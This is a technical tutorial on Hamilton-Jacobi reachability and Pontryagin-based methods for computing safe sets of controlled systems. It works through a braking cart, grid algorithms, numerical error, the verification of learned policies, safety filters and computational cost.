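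*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* proves that once V has converged, the safe control can keep the system within any set V ≥ c, where c ≥ 0. An engineer who wants the cart to stop at least a metre from the wall can use V ≥ 1 without solving the equation again.

Researchers also use an older equation for the shortest time in which the disturbance can force a failure, but that time can jump at the edge of the safe set. For example, at 4 m/s with W = 0.6, a cart just outside the edge hits the wall after nearly 2.9 seconds, while a cart just inside never does. Mitchell and colleagues prefer V because it is continuous there, which makes it easier to approximate on a grid.

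### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient everywhere, but V may not. The first section described a point that drifts towards an obstacle and can steer up or down. On the centre line, steering up and steering down are equally good, and on either side one is better. V therefore has a crease along the line, where its slope jumps.

It would be natural to require the equation only where the gradient exists, but this admits false solutions. Suppose that the cart has lost its brakes and rolls at a steady 1 m/s towards a very long, straight wall. It can still slide sideways at up to 1 m/s, and there is no disturbance. Let D be its distance from the wall and y its sideways position, measured from a chalk line on the floor. Sliding sideways doesn't help, so V = D − τ. The Hamiltonian is −∂V/∂D + |∂V/∂y|, and the function

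D − min { |y|, τ }

also satisfies the equation wherever it has a gradient, with the correct value D at the final time. On the chalk line this function equals D for every horizon. If we trusted it, we would certify a cart 3 m from the wall forever, although the cart will hit the wall in three seconds.

A *viscosity solution* has to pass an additional test at the creases. Wherever a smooth function φ touches V from above, φ must satisfy

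∂φ/∂t + min { 0, H(z, ∇φ) } ≥ 0,

and wherever a smooth function touches V from below, the same expression must be zero or less. Where V is smooth, the two conditions together give back the original equation. The false solution has a ridge along the chalk line, and the function φ = D touches it there from above. This φ doesn't change with time and has no slope in y, so the expression is −1, and the false solution fails the test.

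Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value function is the only viscosity solution of their equation. They assume that the control and disturbance sets are closed and bounded, and that the dynamics are continuous and change at a limited rate as the state changes. Uniqueness follows from a stronger result, the *comparison principle*. A function that passes the test from above and doesn't exceed κ at the final time is a *sub-solution*. The principle implies that a sub-solution is never greater than V, so any state where the sub-solution is zero or more is safe.

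### Reaching as well as avoiding

Keeping clear of failure is one of several tasks that this theory covers. Others are to reach a target in time, to be in a given set at the final time, or to do either of these while avoiding failure. Hirsch and colleagues combine them in one equation. Let r be positive inside the target and ℓ positive inside the set where the system may finish. Then

min { κ − V, max { r − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0,  V(z, T) = min { κ, max { r, ℓ } }.

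Setting r to −∞ and ℓ at least as large as κ recovers the equation for avoiding failure.

The combined task is to reach the target or finish in the final set, staying in the constraint set until then. Solving for each option separately and taking the larger value can reject states from which the combined task is achievable. In one of their examples, a point on a line starts at −2. The control moves it right at up to 1 unit per second, and the disturbance moves it in either direction at up to 1 unit per second. Within four seconds, the point must enter the target, which lies between −1 and 1, or finish below 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the target by pushing steadily left, or make it finish above 1 by pushing steadily right, so neither option can be guaranteed alone. But the disturbance can't prevent both, because a point that finishes above 1 must have passed through the target.

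The combined equation suits a backup plan with two acceptable outcomes, such as one that requires a drone to either reach a landing pad or stay within radio range until a gust passes. The authors cover only finite horizons, and their equation takes no less computation to solve in high dimensions.

### The grid algorithm

For most systems, the engineer solves the equation on a grid, working backward from the final time. The steps for the cart with W = 0.6 are as follows.

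1. *Lay the grid.* Let x run from −5 to 15 m and v from −5 to 5 m/s, both in steps of 0.5. This gives 861 points.
2. *Set the initial values.* Put V = κ = x at every point.
3. *Estimate the slopes.* Divide the difference in V between neighbouring points by their spacing. An *upwind* scheme takes the neighbour towards which the state is moving, because V depends on where the system goes next. A braking cart loses speed, so its slope in v comes from the neighbour at lower speed.
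4. *Compute the Hamiltonian.* Insert the slopes and choose the best control and the worst disturbance. If both enter the dynamics linearly, as here, the choices lie at the ends of their ranges. The common Lax-Friedrichs scheme averages the slopes from the two sides and adds a smoothing term to keep the calculation stable.
5. *Take a time step.* Add h · min{0, H} to V. The step h has to be short enough that the state can't cross more than one cell, and 0.05 s is short enough here. At 6 m and 4 m/s, V falls from 6 to 5.80 after one step and 5.60 after two.
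6. *Test for convergence.* Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the largest change at any point is below a chosen tolerance.
7. *Extract the boundary.* Wherever neighbouring points have values of opposite sign, interpolate to find where V is zero.

Points at the edges of the grid lack some neighbours, so Mitchell and colleagues fill in the missing values by linear extrapolation. Their software, described in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods* (Mitchell, 2007), runs in MATLAB. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) implements the same steps on graphics processors. A later section covers the computing resources that grids require for systems with more state variables.

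### Numerical error

With first-order upwind slopes, the algorithm for the cart settles at values we can work out by hand. At grid points with v > 0, the computed value is x − (v² + vΔ)/2.8, where Δ is the grid spacing in v, while the true value is x − v²/2.8.

| Spacing in v | Computed stopping distance from 4 m/s | Excess over the true 5.71 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 6.43 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 6.07 m | 0.36 m |
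| 0.1 m/s | 5.86 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 5.79 m | 0.07 m |

Halving the grid spacing halves the error, and the error makes the computed safe set smaller than the true one. On the coarsest grid, for example, the computation classifies a cart 6 m from the wall as unsafe even though it is safe.

In other problems, numerical errors make unsafe states appear safe. For example, suppose a post 20 cm wide stands midway between two grid points half a metre apart. The signed distance is 0.15 m at both points, so interpolation gives 0.15 m at the centre of the post, where the true value is −0.10 m. The post is therefore missing from the calculation before the first time step. Smoothing has a similar effect because it lowers ridges in V and raises valleys.

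Mitchell and colleagues say that their schemes aim for accuracy and that the error can have either sign. They tested the software on a pursuit game between two vehicles, which has three state variables and a known solution. The largest error across roughly 240,000 points on the true boundary was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. They also applied precomputed sets to about 1,600 cases from an air traffic control centre in California. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Both results are good evidence that the method works, but neither bounds the error for a new system, where the true boundary is unknown.

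A convergence theorem guarantees that the error disappears as the grid becomes finer, but on its own it doesn't give that bound for the particular grid the engineer uses. Comparing two grids helps to estimate the remaining error. For the cart, halving the spacing from 0.5 to 0.25 shortens the computed distance by 0.36 m. Because the scheme is first-order, about 0.36 m of error should remain. This is still only an estimate, and it can be wrong if both grids miss the same post.

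If the engineer can prove that the computed value never exceeds the true one by more than e, accepting only states whose computed value is at least e is enough. For the cart with the half-metre post, this proof would be impossible until the grid or the initial values captured the post. Another option is a scheme from viability theory, a related branch of mathematics. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some of these schemes guarantee that the computed unsafe set contains the true one, but they locate its boundary only to within a grid cell and give no information outside that set.

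The engineer can also treat the computed function as a guess and check that it is a sub-solution. If it is, the comparison principle makes it a valid certificate, however it was obtained. The formula x − (v² + vΔ)/2.8 passes this check because, while the cart approaches the wall, it never exceeds x and its Hamiltonian is Δ/2, which is positive. The condition also holds at v = 0, where the function has a small ridge. So even the coarse grid leads to a proof for the cart, provided the check covers the states between the grid points.

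The safe control depends on the gradient of V, which can be inaccurate even when V is accurate. For the cart, only the sign of one slope matters, so a moderate error does no harm, but near a crease in V even a small error can change which control is selected.

### Verifying a trained policy

Up to this point the control has been the best one available. To find out where a particular policy π is safe, the engineer replaces u by π(z) and leaves only the disturbance free:

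∂V/∂t = −min { 0, min over w of ∇V·f(z, π(z), w) }.

The result is never higher than V for the best control, and it can be much lower. Suppose that training has produced a policy that lets the cart coast until it is 5 m from the wall and then brakes fully. With W = 0.6, a cart that starts 5 m away at 3 m/s stops after 3.21 m at most. If it starts 10 m away at the same speed, the push accelerates it to 3.87 m/s before the brakes come on, and it then needs 5.36 m. The policy's value there is −0.36 m, although the best control would leave 6.79 m to spare. Starting further away is worse, which a designer might not think to test. (The theory requires dynamics without jumps, so the switch from coasting to braking would need some smoothing before the equation applied.)

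The safe set for a particular policy must be recomputed whenever the policy changes, but the safe set for the best control can be computed once, as long as the disturbance set stays the same, and used to supervise any learner.

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, applied this method to neural network policies, using a second neural network trained on observed movements to model the dynamics. To allow for model error, they measured the standard deviation σ of the model's prediction errors on separate data and included an adversarial disturbance of up to 3σ in each state variable. They first computed a forward tube from the starting region to check whether any trajectory could hit an obstacle. If one could, they computed a backward tube from the obstacles to find which starting states were unsafe.

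If the model errors lie in a box, they add a simple term to the Hamiltonian. When the aim is to avoid a set, the worst errors contribute −(|p₁|d₁ + … + |pₙ|dₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the slopes of V and d₁ to dₙ are the error limits. Gupta and Hwang give the formula with a plus sign, for a target that the robot is meant to reach, and note that the roles are reversed for an unsafe set. Using the plus sign for an obstacle would amount to assuming that model errors always help the robot.

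In their main experiment, a simulated ground robot had to cross a room with two rectangular obstacles. They trained models on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and tested each model's policy after 100, 300 and 600 training episodes. All nine policies were unsafe, even though training penalized collisions. Each forward tube hit the same obstacle and missed the other, and tubes computed with the true dynamics led to the same conclusions. The share of safe starts did not consistently rise or fall with more data or more training, and one policy from the 1,000-sample model had no safe starts.

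The computed set of safe starts agreed closely with randomly sampled trajectories, with small errors for some policies. For a simulated drone with three state variables, the computed set was smaller than the sampled one, so the error was on the cautious side.

The weakest part of the guarantee is the 3σ limit. It comes from errors pooled over the validation data, and a policy may take the robot to places where the model is less accurate than average. Like the cut-offs in the previous section, the limit also allows occasional larger errors, and the chance of at least one grows over a run. The tube also has the numerical errors described above, because Gupta and Hwang computed it with a MATLAB package built on Mitchell's toolbox, although they call it exact.

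Later research has mostly aimed at larger systems. Ganai and colleagues report that grids have been used for systems with at most six state variables, and they review methods that learn the value function together with the policy. Their table lists seven methods that need no model of the dynamics, one of them tested with 112 state variables. Five of the seven considered no disturbance and none considered a worst-case one, so the move to larger systems lost the guarantee that the bounded set was meant to provide.

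## Computing reachable sets with Pontryagin's maximum principle and set difference

A grid stores a value for every state, although the engineer may only need the boundary of a set. Two tools named after Pontryagin work without a grid. The *maximum principle* traces trajectories along the boundary of a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can reach at a given time. The *Pontryagin difference* shrinks a constraint set to leave room for disturbances.

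### Extremals

Suppose that engineers have chosen a backup controller, which leaves the disturbance as the only free input. Write the dynamics under that controller as z' = f(z, w). To find how far the disturbance can drive the state in a direction d within T seconds, we maximize d·z(T). The maximum principle adds a vector p(t), the *costate*, with one component per state variable, and defines the Hamiltonian

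H(z, p, w) = p · f(z, w).

An optimal trajectory has to satisfy three conditions:

1. The state follows z' = f(z, w) from the given start.
2. The costate follows p' = −(∂f/∂z)ᵀp and ends at p(T) = d.
3. At almost every moment, w(t) gives H its largest value over the disturbance set.

A trajectory that satisfies all three is an *extremal*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the opposite sign and calls the result Pontryagin's minimum principle.

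The costate p(t) measures how sensitive the endpoint is to the state at time t, so shifting the state by a small vector s moves the endpoint by about p(t)·s in the direction d. If another disturbance gave a larger p·f at that moment, switching to it briefly would carry the endpoint further in that direction, so the original trajectory could not have been optimal.

Where the reachable set is not convex, some boundary points may not be furthest in any direction, but they are also endpoints of extremals. Das and Ornik (2026) point out in *Input Matrix Optimization for Desired Reachable Set Warping of Linear Systems* that a trajectory that ends on the boundary has been on the boundary at every earlier time. If it had passed through an interior state, the same disturbance would have carried the neighbouring states to a full neighbourhood of the endpoint, so the endpoint would be interior too.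 Colombo and Nguyen (2011), in *On the Minimum Time Function Around the Origin*, state the maximum principle in this form, that a trajectory that ends on the boundary is an extremal. For linear systems the converse also holds, so every extremal ends on the boundary, but for nonlinear systems the conditions are only necessary.

The cart under full brakes is linear. Its costate has a constant component p_x for distance, and a component p_v for speed that changes at the constant rate p_x. Since p_v is a straight line in time, it changes sign at most once. The extreme push is W while p_v is positive and −W while it is negative, so every boundary point comes from a full-strength push that reverses at most once. Here are four of them for a cart that starts 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s and brakes for one second, with W = 0.6:

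| Push | Distance left | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the wall throughout | 2.70 m | 2.6 m/s |
| Away for half a second, then towards | 3.15 m | 2.0 m/s |
| Away throughout | 3.30 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Towards for half a second, then away | 2.85 m | 2.0 m/s |

*Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability* (2026) approximates the reachable set of a linear system by the *convex hull* of such endpoints, the smallest convex set that contains them. *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* (2026) uses the switching times to describe the exact boundary for one class of linear systems, but this description does not extend to higher dimensions or several inputs.

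A hull of finitely many endpoints lies inside the true set, but a safety proof needs an outer estimate, one that contains every reachable state. For a linear system, the same extremals provide this too. No reachable state lies further in direction d than the endpoint for d, so each extremal defines a half-space that contains the whole reachable set. From the first row of the table, for example, it follows that the cart has at least 2.70 m left. The intersection of the half-spaces for many directions encloses the set.

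Linear systems are also easier to compute because their costate equation does not involve the state, so the analyst can solve it backward from d and then simulate the state forward. In a nonlinear system, the state and costate equations depend on each other, and the analyst knows only the initial state and the final costate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* names shooting and collocation as numerical methods for this *two-point boundary value problem*. In shooting, the analyst guesses p(0), integrates both equations forward, compares p(T) with d, and corrects the guess.

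### The cart's boundary, traced backward

Extremals can also trace the boundary of the safe set. *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2013), which treats control without disturbances, divides that boundary into two parts. One part lies on the edge of the constraint set, where the system can still move inward or along the edge. The other part, called the *barrier*, lies inside the constraint set. Extremals trace it backward in time from points where a trajectory touches the edge tangentially.

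For the cart, the first part is x = 0 with v ≤ 0. The barrier starts at (0, 0), where the cart touches the wall at zero speed. The costate there is the gradient of the distance x, which is (1, 0). Going back s seconds, the costate equation gives p = (1, −s), and the Hamiltonian is

H = −v + s(u − w).

The controller makes H as large as possible with u = 2, and the disturbance makes it as small as possible with w = W. (At s = 0 the inputs drop out of H, but a single instant has no effect on the trajectory.) Integrating backward from (0, 0) with full braking and full push gives

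v = (2 − W)s,  x = (2 − W)s²/2,

and eliminating s gives x = v²/(2(2 − W)), the stopping distance from the first section. One curve gives the exact answer, which the 861-point grid of the previous section only approximated.

The costate (1, −s) equals the gradient of the value function, (1, −v/(2 − W)), at every point of the curve because extremals are the *characteristic curves* of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Where the value function is smooth, the partial differential equation reduces along each curve to ordinary differential equations for the state and the gradient. *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) explains that methods based on these curves can evaluate the solution at one starting state without computing it anywhere else. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of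 curves the engineer needs, not with the size of a grid. Covering the whole boundary still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, because with n state variables the boundary has n − 1 dimensions and each curve covers only one of them.

*Barriers in Nonlinear Control Systems with Mixed Constraints* (2015) explicitly links the boundary to the value function for systems without disturbances. A state is on the boundary exactly when the worst constraint value along the trajectory is zero under the best control, or V = 0 in the previous section's notation.

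### Curves that cross and curves that are missing

Colombo and Nguyen discuss a system whose reachable set from the origin is non-convex at every positive time. A point can move horizontally and vertically at up to 1 unit per second in each direction, while a current carries it left at a speed equal to the square of its height:

y₁' = −y₂² + u₁,  y₂' = u₂.

After one second, the point can be at (−1.33, 1) or (−1.33, −1), because the current is strongest far from the centre line. On the centre line, the point can get no further left than −1.08, so the left side of the reachable set has a dent.

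If the point pushes left for the whole second, moving up for 0.4 s and then down for 0.6 s, it ends at (−1.05, −0.2). This path satisfies all the conditions of the maximum principle. Moving down for 0.6 s and then up for 0.4 s takes the point further left at the same height, to (−1.14, −0.2). The first path is an extremal that ends inside the reachable set, because curves that went up first have crossed curves that went down first.

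Extremals leave a gap on the right side. The point gets furthest right, to (1, 0), by staying on the centre line, out of the current. The vertical component of the costate is then zero, so the third condition allows any vertical motion. If the initial costate points right with even a slight upward component, the conditions require full speed upward and the path ends at (0.67, 1). An analyst who integrates from a thousand random initial costates would almost certainly find no endpoint with y₁ above 0.67. If failure began at y₁ = 0.9, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

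A game between control and disturbance requires more checks. The backward trace of the cart paired one control with one disturbance, but the controller must be able to respond to every possible disturbance. The certificate in the first section already proves that it can for the cart. In other games, the analyst has to confirm that the Hamiltonian has the same value whichever side chooses first, which is not true for the reversible pedal in the previous section. If two families of curves cross, the analyst must also discard the parts beyond the crossing, where one side could do better by switching to the other family.

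### Convex hulls of reachable sets

With a fixed controller and suitable assumptions, sampling initial costates can recover everything that a convex hull needs. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, prove this for dynamics of the form z' = f(t, z) + g(t, z)w. They make four assumptions:

- f and g are smooth, with limits on how fast they and their slopes change.
- g is an invertible matrix, so there are as many independent disturbances as state variables.
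- The disturbance set is bounded and convex, with a smooth boundary that curves everywhere, like that of a ball or an ellipsoid.
- The initial state is known exactly or lies in a set of the same kind.

Under these assumptions, exactly one disturbance maximizes the Hamiltonian at each moment. If the disturbances lie in a ball of radius r, the maximizer is the vector of length r in the direction of gᵀp, and gᵀp is never zero on an extremal. The previous example had a gap because its inputs lie in a square. If they lay in a disc, a slight upward component of the costate would produce only a slight upward motion.

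The length of the costate has no effect on the trajectory, so only its initial direction matters. *Invariant Sets and Boundary Systems of Nonautonomous Differential Inclusions* (2026) uses this fact to describe the boundary of a set that bounded disturbances cannot push the state out of. Its equations are those of the maximum principle with the costate rescaled to length one.

There is then no boundary value problem to solve. The analyst chooses an initial costate on the unit sphere, integrates the equations once and records the state trajectory. Every reachable state that is furthest in some direction is among the endpoints. Some endpoints may lie inside the reachable set, but they don't change its convex hull. Lew and colleagues prove that the hull of the endpoints, taken over all initial directions, equals the hull of the reachable set at every time up to T, so one integration per direction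 is enough to compute the whole tube.

A computer can try only finitely many directions. If every direction on the sphere is within δ of a sampled one, the error in the hull is at most

½(L + M)δ²,

where L limits how fast the endpoint changes with the initial direction and M limits how fast that rate changes. (This δ is a spacing, not a probability.) With two state variables, 100 evenly spaced directions give δ = 0.031. If L and M are both 1, the error is at most 0.001, while a simpler bound, Lδ, gives 0.031. The sampled hull lies inside the true one, so a proof has to pad it by the bound, and the engineer needs reliable values of L and M. The number of directions for a given δ grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

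The cart violates the assumption that g is invertible, because its push changes the speed but not the position directly. In systems with several disturbances, engineers may also want to use a box as the disturbance set, but the theorem excludes boxes because they have flat sides and corners. Lew and colleagues handle a box by computing with one rounded set inside it and another around it. The two results converge as the rounded sets approach the box. To make up for missing disturbances, such as one acting directly on the cart's position, they add fictitious ones scaled by a small number ε. The computed hull then contains the true hull, with an error proportional to ε. For the cart with W = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, this adds a drift of at most 0.06 m/s, or 17 cm over the longest stop from 4 m/s.

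Lew and colleagues tested a system with two state variables under a neural network controller. They computed hulls from 1,000 sampled initial directions, and all 100,000 simulated runs with random disturbances stayed inside them. Hulls fitted to random runs were orders of magnitude less accurate, because a random disturbance rarely pushes in the worst direction for the whole run. A formal method called ReachLP gave an enclosure too large to show that the controller was stable. They measured these errors against the same algorithm run with 10,000 directions, which is reasonable given the theorem but not an independent check. The smoothness assumption also rules out policies with ReLU units, whose response has kinks, unless the engineer smooths them.

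In another experiment, a controller for a simulated spacecraft had to keep its rotation rates and torques within limits. It planned with 50 sampled directions and tightened the limits by the error bound. In 100 runs with random disturbances and starting states, it never violated a limit, and it replanned about 20 times a second on a laptop. For one planned trajectory, the sets took 350 microseconds to compute. Random sampling took 150 microseconds but underestimated the sets. A method that bounds the error of a linear model took 35 microseconds, but its sets were so large that a controller using them would have rejected the plan.

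If the constraint set is convex, checking the convex hull gives the same answer as checking the reachable set itself, because a convex set contains the reachable set exactly when it contains the hull. Limits on speed or torque, or a single flat wall, can therefore be checked on the hull without false alarms. To certify a backup controller, the engineer checks that the hull lies inside the constraint set at every moment and inside the resting region at the end.

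If the constraint set is not convex, a hull that misses every obstacle still establishes safety, but an overlap is inconclusive. In the example with the current, the hull contains (−1.2, 0), which the point cannot reach. Lew and colleagues suggest splitting the sphere of directions into regions and taking the union of the regions' hulls. Their theorem does not cover this union, which can have holes. If the endpoints formed a circle, the hulls of its four quarter arcs would miss the centre.

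### Boundary trajectories as training data

Extremals can help choose the states on which a learning algorithm trains, even if they prove nothing by themselves. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, train a neural network to approximate a value function for a racing car. The network is part of a *safety filter*, which changes the driver's commands as little as possible while keeping the car on the track. Training adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states, but evenly spread samples include few states near the boundary of the safe set.

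Dallas and colleagues therefore look for trajectories that barely stay on the track. At the moment of contact with the edge, such a trajectory must run parallel to it. If h is zero at the edge and positive on the track, the conditions there are

h = 0,  p = ∇h,  p · f = 0,

with f evaluated at the control that maximizes the Hamiltonian. For the cart, these conditions pick out (0, 0) with p = (1, 0), where the backward trace began. The algorithm finds points that satisfy them by gradient descent, integrates backward and adds the states along each curve to the training data. A curve that has strayed from the boundary wastes some samples but does not attach wrong values to them, because the training only checks the equation there.

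The car model has eight physical state variables and no disturbance. The simulated track has turns of 12 m radius and edges 3 m either side of the centre line. In every comparison, 60% of the samples were boundary samples, taken either from the maximum principle or uniformly along the boundary. Dallas and colleagues trained four networks for each setting. Some of the failure rates are given below.

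| Training | Uniform sampling | Maximum principle |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, 4.5 s horizon | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, 6 s horizon | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Longer training shrank the advantage and brought the failure rate down to 0.08. The team also measured the overlap between each learned safe set and a reference set, where 1 is a perfect match. With two layers and 30,000 epochs, the overlap was 0.70 for the maximum principle and 0.40 for uniform sampling. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, it was 0.75 and 0.72, respectively. The reference set also came from a neural network, trained longer and on more data, so these figures measure agreement with a better approximation, not with the true safe set.

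On a real car, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s before the turns. The car stayed on the track, and each decision took about 3 milliseconds. In a simulation of one turn, the driver's unfiltered commands took the car off the track. These results support using the sampling method to train faster, but they do not certify the filter, because the value function is learned and the failure rate is 0.08.

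### The Pontryagin difference

For two sets A and B, the Pontryagin difference is

A ⊖ B = { a : a + b ∈ A for every b in B }.

It contains the points of A that stay in A after any shift by an element of B. The cart's controls lie in [−2, 2] and the pushes in [−W, W], and

[−2, 2] ⊖ [−W, W] = [−(2 − W), 2 − W].

This explains the 2 − W in the stopping distance. A controller that reserves enough braking to cancel any push has 2 − W left for slowing down. At W = 2 the set difference contains only zero, and for larger W it is empty.

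To check a backup controller, the engineer first computes the *nominal* trajectory, which the system follows without disturbances. Let E(t) contain every deviation from it that the disturbances can cause by time t, so that E(t) is the cross-section of the tube. If C is the constraint set, the real state stays in C whatever the deviation exactly when

nominal state at time t ∈ C ⊖ E(t).

Suppose the cart starts 6 m from the wall, moving toward it at 4 m/s with full brakes. Its nominal distance from the wall is 6 − 4t + t², and a push of at most 0.6 m/s² can change that distance by up to 0.3t² either way. Since C requires x ≥ 0, the nominal distance must be at least 0.3t².

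| Time | Nominal distance | Required by C ⊖ E(t) | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.00 m | 0.30 m | 2.70 m |
| 2 s | 2.00 m | 1.20 m | 0.80 m |
| 2.86 s | 2.73 m | 2.45 m | 0.29 m |
| 3 s | 3.00 m | 2.70 m | 0.30 m |

The nominal cart stops after two seconds and then, with u still at 2, rolls back from the wall. The worst-case cart is still approaching the wall at two seconds and stops after 2.86 seconds. Ending the check when the nominal cart stops would overstate the worst-case cart's remaining distance to the wall by half a metre.

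The maximum principle can supply the numbers for this check. If a flat face limits the state by a·z ≤ b, the difference replaces b by b minus the largest value of a·e over the deviations e in E(t). For a linear system, one extremal gives that value. The cart has one wall, so it needs one extremal, the full push. (Engineers can also estimate E(t) from sampled runs, which brings back the sampling error from the first section.)

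The tube widens quickly here because the backup controller does not correct deviations. Correcting them would keep the tube narrower but use part of the control range. The engineer subtracts that part from the range available for the nominal plan, as in the interval calculation above.

### The recursion for linear systems

The tube check covers one backup controller. For a linear system, repeated differences can also find the states from which *any* control works. Let the next state be Fz + Ku + Gw, where F, K and G are matrices, with u in a control set U and w in a disturbance set Ω. Start with S₀ = C and compute

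Sₖ₊₁ = C ∩ { z : Fz + Ku ∈ Sₖ ⊖ GΩ for some u in U }.

The set Sₖ contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure for k steps. The set difference ensures that at least one control leads the system into Sₖ under every disturbance. If Sₖ₊₁ equals Sₖ, the recursion has found the safe set, and the controller can keep the system in it indefinitely.

With half-second steps, W = 0.6, and control and push constant within each step, the recursion requires these distances for a cart moving at 4 m/s:

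| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.83 m | 3.30 m | 4.43 m | 5.20 m | 5.63 m | 5.70 m | 5.70 m |

The sets shrink towards the safe set from outside, so stopping the recursion early is dangerous. After four steps, the set still includes a cart at 5.3 m, which cannot stop in time against the full push. The final value is 1.4 cm below the true 5.71 m because the recursion checks the cart only every half second. A cart that starts 5.70 m away could go 1.4 cm through the wall and back between two checks.

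*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) runs the recursion on the failure set instead. Each step adds the states from which, for every control, some disturbance leads into the set found so far. This reverses the roles of control and disturbance, so the disturbance enlarges the set and the control shrinks it through a Pontryagin difference.

Failure sets often consist of several pieces, and we have to compute the difference for their union rather than for each piece separately. For example, [0, 1] and [1, 2] each shrink to nothing when we subtract [−0.6, 0.6], but their union, [0, 2], shrinks to [0.6, 1.4]. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the convex hull of the pieces and then remove every point from which some control leads into a gap between them.

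The resulting *Robust Action Governor* sits between the learner and the system. If an action could lead out of the safe set, the governor replaces it with the closest action that keeps the next state inside for every disturbance in Ω. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that learns to follow another car at a headway of 1.5 seconds. The headway had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds, counting any speed below 5 m/s as 5 m/s. The follower could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the disturbance was the leader's acceleration or braking of up to 1.5 m/s².

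The initial policy aimed for 2.5 seconds, outside the constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning violated the constraint often at first and occasionally even after training. With the governor, the learner never violated it during training or in later tests, and it improved faster. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds to compute.

The theory predicts this, as long as its conditions hold. The team took the leader's speeds during training from a standard city driving cycle and derived the acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² from the same cycle, so the training did not test the limit. An emergency stop by the leader would exceed it several times over. The team also computed only ten steps of the recursion, or five seconds. Their proof of permanent safety uses the set to which the recursion converges, so it covers the computed set only if that set had stopped changing by then.

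The recursion applies directly only to linear models, and treating the nonlinear remainder as a disturbance makes the safe set smaller. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces this loss by allowing uncertain model parameters and a different linear model in each region of the state space. The paper applies this version to the soft landing of a mass attached to a spring and a damper.

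## What the computation costs and how structure reduces it

A grid computation gives the whole safe set at once, even for nonlinear dynamics, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Memory and running time

The running time is the number of grid points times the number of time steps times the number of sweeps per step, divided by the number of updates the computer makes per second. For the cart's 861-point grid, 72 steps of 0.05 s cover the longest stop, from 5 m/s. With one sweep per step, the computation takes about 62,000 updates, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

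The table assumes 100 points per dimension and 4 bytes per value. Its last column also assumes 200 time steps, three sweeps per step (as in a common third-order scheme) and a billion updates per second.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for V | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kB | 6 ms |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB | 0.6 s |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB | 1 minute |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB | 1.7 hours |
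| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 7 days |

These figures understate the time and memory that larger systems need, because each update needs a slope in every dimension and a solver usually stores several arrays as large as V. With n state variables, doubling the grid points per dimension multiplies the memory by 2ⁿ and the time by 2ⁿ⁺¹, since the time step has to halve as well.

### Measured times

*A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) quotes a computing time of three days for a system with four state variables. The figure comes from *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018), which used Mitchell's toolbox as a benchmark for its own method. The system was a unicycle with no disturbance, on a grid with 121 points per dimension. A two-variable problem with the same spacing took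 20 seconds. The larger grid has 14,641 times as many points and took about 13,000 times as long, so computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

The table compares these times with two later sets of measurements. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports times on a laptop. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports times for a solver written for graphics processors.

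| Source | Hardware | State variables | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2018 | Intel i7-5820K | 4 | 214 million | 3 days |
| Herbert and colleagues, 2021 | 2015 MacBook Pro | 4 | 5.8 million | 1.6 hours |
| Weekly and Bayen, 2026 | Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada | 3 | 1.0 million | 0.10 s |
| Weekly and Bayen, 2026 | Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada | 4 | 6.8 million | 0.22 s |
| Weekly and Bayen, 2026 | Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor | 4 | 0.9 million | 0.05 s |

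The rows use different dynamics and horizons, so the ratios between their times reflect more than progress in solvers. On the same RTX card, an established open-source solver took 3.9 s for a problem that Weekly and Bayen's solver finished in 0.22 s. The three-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a four-dimensional problem takes in 2026. Computation time still grows exponentially with dimension. In four dimensions, going from 31 to 51 points per dimension should multiply the time by 12, and the measured increase was a factor of 13.5.

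The fastest times come from coarse grids. On the RTX card, the four-variable solver can refresh its result 61 times a second with 31 points per dimension, but only 4.5 times a second with 51. Thirty-one points over the cart's 20 metres would be 67 cm apart.

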